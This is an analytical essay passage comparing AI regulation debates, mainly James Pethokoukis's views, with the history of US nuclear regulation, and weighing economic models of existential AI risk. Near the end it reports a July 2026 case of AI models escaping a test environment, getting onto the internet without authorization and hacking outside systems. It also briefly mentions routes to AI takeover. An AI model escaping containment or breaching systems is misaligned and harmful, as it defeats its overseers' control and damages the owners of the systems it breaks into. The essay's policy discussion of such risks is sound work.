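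Klein asked Pethokoukis whether he wanted no regulation of AI at all. Pethokoukis said he would think hard about "very specific use cases" and existing laws, and would otherwise follow the example of the 1990s. Klein answered that when governments get the early rules wrong, people often correct them too late and too aggressively. He called the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, "the real decelerationists", because an unrestrained industry would cause harm, lose the public's trust and bring on severe regulation. Klein thought, based on his reporting in Congress, that the visible caution of Altman and other AI executives was leading to less regulation.

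Pethokoukis asked why Klein was confident that anyone could get the rules right so early. NEPA's problems had shown up quickly, he said, and nobody had fixed them. Klein said he had no such confidence, but he could not make sense of Pethokoukis's politics. If people are as risk-averse as Pethokoukis believes, Klein argued, they will react fiercely when something goes wrong. Klein then brought up nuclear power, saying that public fear and "a couple of major events", Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had led to rules that choked the industry. Telling people not to be afraid, he said, would not prevent a repeat.

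Klein's history needs correcting, because neither Three Mile Island nor Chernobyl can have started the decline. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors in large numbers four years before the first accident and more than a decade before the second. Distrust did come before the accidents, though. The AEC lost credibility when it tried to keep its failed cooling tests quiet, and it lost in court over Calvert Cliffs because it had read an environmental law as narrowly as it could. Both episodes support Klein's broader point that people who seem careless about safety can bring stricter rules on themselves.

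The history of nuclear power doesn't show that early regulation prevents a backlash. Reactors needed federal permits from the beginning, and the public turned against them anyway, partly because the agency that issued the permits also promoted the industry. An AI regulator that Congress or the public saw as too close to the companies could also fail to prevent a backlash.

Pethokoukis had already discussed the backlash argument in an interview with Howell, which AEI published four days before the Klein episode came out. He described the argument fairly, then objected that it assumes "you know what needs to be regulated against." Howell agreed and preferred to wait for more information, with legal tools ready in case of a disaster. She also cited a Stanford count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with the number of uses. But the count includes only recorded incidents,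 and a low total is little comfort to anyone worried about one very large accident. American reactors also had few serious accidents, yet the one at Three Mile Island changed the rules for every plant in the country.

On The Ezra Klein Show he gave a different answer, which comes from the central idea of his book. People become more confident and less averse to risk when the economy is growing fast. He thought it was no coincidence that the government regulated the internet lightly during the boom of the late 1990s, or that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act during the boom of the 1960s. Another period of rapid growth would make people more willing to "go easy on AI".

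Klein pointed out that the restrictive rules of the 1970s came at the end of a long boom. Pethokoukis conceded that at a certain point people become willing to accept less growth. He hoped they had learned from fifty years in which caution turned out to be "the riskiest possible thing" and would behave differently this time.

Klein has the stronger argument in this exchange. Pethokoukis said earlier in the interview that people care more about the environment as they get richer, so by his own account growth can increase the demand for regulation as well as reduce it. He also expects AI to produce much of the growth that would make people tolerant of AI, but legislators were writing rules in 2024, before that growth had arrived. His last answer depends on voters drawing the same lesson from the 1970s as he does.

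Pethokoukis accepts that a technology needs public consent. In October 2024, when Amazon was backing new nuclear projects, he argued that AI's demand for electricity could help nuclear power win a "societal license". On this view, people will accept reactors if they can see what they get in return. Showing people the benefits might work for AI as well, though it would do little to reassure those who mainly fear an accident.

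### Reactors as a model for AI rules

Others used the nuclear comparison to argue for stricter rules. In October 2023 Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and later a co-author of *Fission for Algorithms*, published *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* in TIME. She doubted that AI might soon cause human extinction, a claim she thought relied on an unproven leap from chatbots to general intelligence. But she argued that laboratories which compare their products to nuclear technology should accept the kind of regulation that nuclear plants face. She was not responding to Pethokoukis.

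Khlaaf and her co-author Sofia Guerra both favour nuclear power, according to AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*. Guerra says that nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", through slow licensing and the study of past failures. She looks at the hundred or so reactors that ran for decades with very few serious accidents, while Pethokoukis focuses on the reactors that nobody built. The American system produced both results, but neither alone shows how much of the regulation was necessary or how much was wasteful.

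In an article in The Hill, *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, Aguirre asks readers to imagine that companies have learned to build fusion plants and that the prototypes work, but nobody can show that they are safe. In this scenario, thousands of scientists warn that the plants might leak or explode, or in an extreme case ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. Some plants are already leaking. The companies build bigger ones anyway, and one plans to sell a kit for use at home.

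Aguirre thinks AI is in a very similar position. He wants a federal registry of the largest training runs, the power to order a pause, and legal liability for developers. Above all, he wants developers to prove a system is safe before they release it, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. This is close to what Howell calls the precautionary principle. The thought experiment is persuasive partly because Aguirre assumes the point in dispute. In his story, experts have tried and failed to rule out the end of the world. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is far smaller, or that existing law can handle it, will not accept that the two cases are alike.

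AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites the nuclear stall in arguing that heavy regulation has stopped progress in single industries while the rest of society moved on, and that this could plausibly happen to AI. If so, Pethokoukis is right that regulation can stall a technology, though Aguirre might welcome that result.

Although Pethokoukis and Aguirre reach different conclusions, both say that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do. Pethokoukis worries about bad rules that nobody can undo, and Aguirre has the same worry about disasters.

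How much the persistence of a bad rule matters depends on the size of the disaster it is meant to prevent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule costs $10 billion a year in lost benefits. The total is $50 billion if Congress repeals it after five years and $500 billion if it lasts for fifty. To be worth having, a rule against a $1 trillion disaster would need to cut the chance of that disaster by 5 percentage points in the first case and 50 in the second, so persistence matters enormously, as Pethokoukis says. For a $100 trillion disaster, even the fifty-year rule would need to cut the chance by only half a percentage point.

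## Public fear, catastrophic risk and disclosure rules, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Pethokoukis considered how large an AI disaster might be in his newsletter essay *AI acceleration*. The essay discusses a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, who study whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero.

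### Whether faster progress is safer

Pethokoukis takes two arguments from their work. First, a society that advances quickly spends less time in each dangerous phase. If safe AI is ten steps away, he says, taking those steps in five years means less exposure than taking them in twenty. Second, richer societies spend more on safety, so risk rises as dangerous technologies spread, then falls once people are rich enough to prefer safety to further growth. The paper concludes that concern for survival "should typically motivate speeding rather than slowing technological development."

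The argument about time works only for what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "state risk". This risk builds up with every year a society spends at a dangerous level of technology, as it does while countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch. They treat it separately from "transition risk", which comes from developing the new technology. The table applies invented figures to Pethokoukis's ten steps and shows the total chance of catastrophe.

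| Source of risk | Ten steps in 20 years | Ten steps in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent for each year | 9.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 1 percent for each step | 9.6 percent | 9.6 percent |
| 1 percent for each step, or 2 percent if developers hurry | 9.6 percent | 18.3 percent |

Pethokoukis counts years in his example, so it fits the top row. People who fear that a laboratory will lose control of a new system worry mostly about the steps. In their view, speed doesn't reduce the risk, and it adds to the risk if developers skip tests to save time.

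The argument about wealth is hard to reconcile with his view of nuclear power. In the model, rich societies become safer because they pay for safety, partly through regulation. Pethokoukis accepts this and adds that they sometimes regulate too much. But the American nuclear rules of the 1970s, which followed a long boom, look like the kind of regulation that reduces risk in the model. Nothing in the model suggests that a country could be as safe without such rules.

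Pethokoukis also reports the dissent of Chad Jones, another Stanford economist, who finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about AI. Even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction, because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a life at today's income is worth 6 and a life at infinite income is worth only 7. Gambling on infinite income is then worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and left income unchanged, each life would be worth 12, and the gamble would be worthwhile up to a one-in-two chance of extinction.

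### What a planner would give up

In March 2025 Pethokoukis discussed a stricter calculation by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who consider AI that takes control either because people hand over authority for efficiency or because it pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. According to Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, they find that the acceptable risk of extinction is less than one in 100,000 if people are as risk-averse as research suggests. They also find that a rational society would give up more than 90 percent of its consumption to avoid the danger, even if people are much less risk-averse.

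Growiec and Prettner cite forecasters on the website Metaculus, who put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 percent, including about 8 percentage points from AI. The AI risk alone is 8,000 times the acceptable level. Other estimates of the danger from AI range from computer scientist Yann LeCun's zero to almost 100 percent.

In a separate paper that Pethokoukis also describes, Jones estimates that governments should spend at least 1 percent of economic output a year on making AI safer, with an average of 8 percent across many scenarios. One percent of American output in 2025 was about $300 billion. Growiec and Prettner put actual spending on AI safety in 2020 at $50 million.

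Pethokoukis interprets the Growiec and Prettner paper as a case for ending AI development altogether. He mainly replies that its conclusions depend on unprovable assumptions about risk and the value of the future, and that small changes to those assumptions produce different advice. This criticism is fair against a precise limit such as one in 100,000, but much weaker against the case for spending more, and he concedes that the paper supports "some" increase. He also repeats his book's suggestion that a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be warranted.

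He also thinks the paper neglects dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. But the estimates he quotes from it make this objection hard to defend. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 16.7 percent, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. If AI eliminated every other danger on Ord's list, it would remove less than 7 points of risk while adding 10. On the Metaculus figures, it would remove 1 and add 8. These numbers are guesses, but if Pethokoukis rejects them, his argument depends on AI being far safer than Ord and the Metaculus forecasters believe.

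### Reactor accidents have a worst case

The economics matters for the nuclear comparison because the harm from a reactor accident is limited, while the harm from advanced AI may not be. Chernobyl and Fukushima, the only two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, were terrible for the people near them, but governments elsewhere could study them and change their own plants. If Americans regulated too strictly after Three Mile Island, they lost cheap electricity. Rules that were too lax might have led to more accidents, but regulators could then have tightened them.

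Pethokoukis's general answer to danger depends on this kind of second chance. He argues in his book that rich, technologically advanced nations can "solve problems as they happen", without perfect foresight. He also quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who said that people who must know how everything will turn out can do nothing at all. The 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry fits their argument well because it led to a new fire rule, but nobody could write a new rule after extinction.

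The objection matters only if such a catastrophe is possible, and Pethokoukis has doubts about that. He relies on the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls the fear of murderous AI a "category error" because software isn't alive and doesn't want anything. This is the weakest part of his reply, because a reactor doesn't want anything either and can still melt down. Two of Growiec and Prettner's five routes to disaster don't require AI to have a will to survive. In one, AI stops working after people have come to depend on it. In the other, AI lets the side effects of growth build up until they are lethal.

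The nuclear history is therefore a better guide to ordinary AI harms, such as fraud or a faulty medical device, than to extreme ones. Pethokoukis could be right about how rules outlive their purpose and still have no answer for someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at even 1 percent.

Pethokoukis does not entirely dismiss catastrophic risks from AI. Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, a reader's annotated guide to his newsletter, summarizes a July 2025 post in which he criticized the Trump administration's AI plan for not addressing how to govern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also summarizes a September post on how loud warnings of doom can backfire, because people who doubt they will live to benefit from prevention have less reason to invest in it.

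### Social licence after an accident

Pethokoukis also wrote about public fear in *How AI anxiety threatens a new age of progress*, after Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI coding tool in a cyberattack. He argues that AI, nuclear power and spaceflight depend on public consent, or "social licence", as much as on good engineering. He says accidents will happen in all three, and that an Up Wing country treats them as feedback and keeps building, while a Down Wing country retreats, as America did from nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

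In 2024 Pethokoukis stressed bad laws that nobody repeals, but here the law matters less than the mood of the people who demand it. This argument has the same timing problem as Klein's, because reactor orders collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island. The reaction to the accident does partly support him, since nobody was injured and the harm alone cannot explain the fear.

In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew the opposite policy conclusion from the same history. Its paper *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* also warns against heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears, but it recommends preventing accidents, because one large disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could turn the public against AI. For that reason, the paper calls the reported plans to dismantle the government's AI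 Safety Institute a "self-inflicted wound".

CNAS supports this with figures on public opinion and construction. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans wanted more nuclear power, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed expansion. A statistical analysis links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and after Chernobyl countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build reactors. The construction figures probably overstate the accidents' effect. American reactor orders had already fallen by about 90 percent between 1973 and 1975, and unless the analysis accounted for that decline, it attributes some of it to Three Mile Island. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, which urges people who want faster AI to campaign for safety, has the same problem when it blames the stall on disasters rather than activists.

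Still, the CNAS policy is more practical than trying to change the national mood. A government can fund testing or require better security, but it can't easily make voters less afraid. Pethokoukis's own premise also supports the policy. If Americans panic as easily as he thinks, even a harmless accident would set the AI industry back, so the industry has a strong interest in avoiding one.

### A report card instead of a permit

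In the spring of 2026 pre-approval of AI models became a real possibility. Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos model to the public for the time being, because internal tests showed that it could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House then asked the company not to give more customers access. Pethokoukis (2026) writes in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* that Vice President Vance summoned the heads of AI companies to discuss how small banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves. Pethokoukis responded "Yikes" to another idea the administration was considering, which was to require approval of advanced models, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it.

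According to Personal Learnings' summary, Pethokoukis would instead require laboratories to disclose their safety practices publicly and have them independently verified. He rejects an approval system because AI is mostly a general-purpose technology that existing law covers, and because expensive approvals would protect the largest companies from competition. The summary leaves open who would verify the practices and what would happen to a laboratory with a bad report.

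Others share his doubts about the FDA model. An AEI colleague objects that AI models are not drugs. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, conclude that a simple version of approval regulation would suit frontier AI (the most advanced models) poorly. They define approval regulation as a system that sets minimum requirements for experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. A drug trial can test one compound against one disease, but a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list. Laboratories also revise their models often, so a rule like the one at Vogtle, requiring a formal amendment for each small design change, would be much more burdensome for AI.

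By mid-2026 the United States had a kind of pre-approval without a law. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes how the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears and apparently had OpenAI limit GPT 5.6 to a small group of American companies. Nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a laboratory had to do to get permission. The AEC's procedures were slow, but a utility knew which reviews it had to pass. Despite its limits, a report card with published standards would be an improvement.

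Independent verification is the most important part of the proposal. Fortune (2026) points out that the public sees only what AI companies choose to disclose, and that the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing a test. It draws comparisons with aviation, medicine and accounting. Aircraft and drugs need approval before anyone can use them, whereas an outside auditor checks a company's accounts and leaves investors to decide what to do. Auditing is close to a report card, and it works tolerably well because investors can sell their shares, but people living near a water utility have no similar way to avoid harm if hackers attack it with a new model.

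The nuclear comparison is also a weaker argument against permits than it sounds. In one online forum discussion, a participant complained that people often treat the claim that regulation killed nuclear power as enough to show that the government should not do the same to AI. Another replied that overregulation did play a huge part in making reactors uncompetitive. The first participant deferred to experts on the history but doubted that AI could follow the same path. For that to happen, they argued, rule changes would have to interrupt training runs and make AI too expensive to compete with human workers, and the industry would then have to lose so many skilled people that repealing the rules could not revive it.

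That does seem unlikely. Rule changes were costly for reactors partly because builders had to redo finished concrete and steel while paying interest for years. An AI lab can train a model in months and copy it almost for free. A permit system could still hold AI back by delaying releases, but that is a different mechanism, and reactor costs are weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

### Data centres and a ban on superintelligence

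In mid-2026, Pethokoukis returned to the subject of public opposition in the Faster, Please! piece *The axis of US decline*. He argues that the same activists now oppose data centres, AI and nuclear power. He suspects that some of them see data centres as a new way to attack the nuclear revival, because technology companies are paying for much of it. Amazon has put more than $300 million into the reactor company X-Energy, and Constellation Energy is restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 12 percent by 2028.

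His evidence for a single movement is mixed. About two hundred environmental groups signed a letter demanding a halt to new data centres. The Sierra Club, his main example of a group that opposes nuclear energy, did not sign it, although its web page on data centres is almost entirely critical. He also calls most public worries about electricity and water unfounded but does not show why. In October 2024 he hoped that AI's need for power would make reactors more popular. The polls that alarmed him in 2026 suggest that reactors could instead become unpopular along with the data centres they supply.

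The same essay imagines that the country had carried out a 1960s AEC "plan" for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. That number was a forecast, and utilities never ordered close to that many. Pethokoukis asked the AI model Claude to write the alternative history and make it Up Wing, so it illustrates his hopes but is not evidence for them.

On 21 September Pethokoukis turned to people who want to outlaw superintelligence. *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* summarizes Pethokoukis (2026) as attributing their calls for a permanent ban to an aversion, found across the political spectrum, to the risk and disruption of market capitalism. He calls the demand "inevitable". In 2023 he had correctly predicted that the precautionary principle would lead to a campaign for a permanent pause.

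### The July 2026 incident and the executives' proposals

Aversion to capitalism is a poor explanation for some of the alarm in 2026. CNAS reports that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment, getting onto the internet without authorization and hacking into outside systems.

The incident is evidence against Andreessen's argument, because it shows that software can break into other people's computers without being alive. A supporter of Pethokoukis could reply that OpenAI disclosed the escape and that companies can now learn from it, as he recommends.

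A report card or an FDA-style permit might not have prevented the models' escape, because both mainly check finished products and the escape happened during testing. The closest equivalent to a reactor's construction permit would be rules on training and testing inside the laboratory, which are more intrusive than anything Pethokoukis has proposed.

Some AI executives now want such rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" and argued that AI advances much faster than Congress can act. Pethokoukis had similarly predicted in March 2025 that AI would outpace both regulators and companies' own safeguards. But he concluded that the government should adjust its approach as it learns, while Amodei thinks it needs stronger powers soon.

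In September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Pethokoukis has a related worry, that large companies may welcome rules that keep out smaller ones. A financial motive is a good reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

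Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, a "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier itself. The assessments, audits and inside evaluators are compatible with Pethokoukis's report card and would settle who checks it. The speed limit is closer to the controls he opposes. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

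Even 90 days is about a twelfth of the time Longstreth and colleagues give for a reactor permit in 1970. The period is also fixed, so a company could plan around it, which utilities waiting for the AEC could not do. Pethokoukis might reply that reactor reviews were also short at first and grew longer.

It is unclear whether Pethokoukis has responded directly to the incident or to Amodei. His report-card post came out before both. His September article appeared about a week after Amodei's first call to slow down, but its summary mentions neither the incident nor Amodei.
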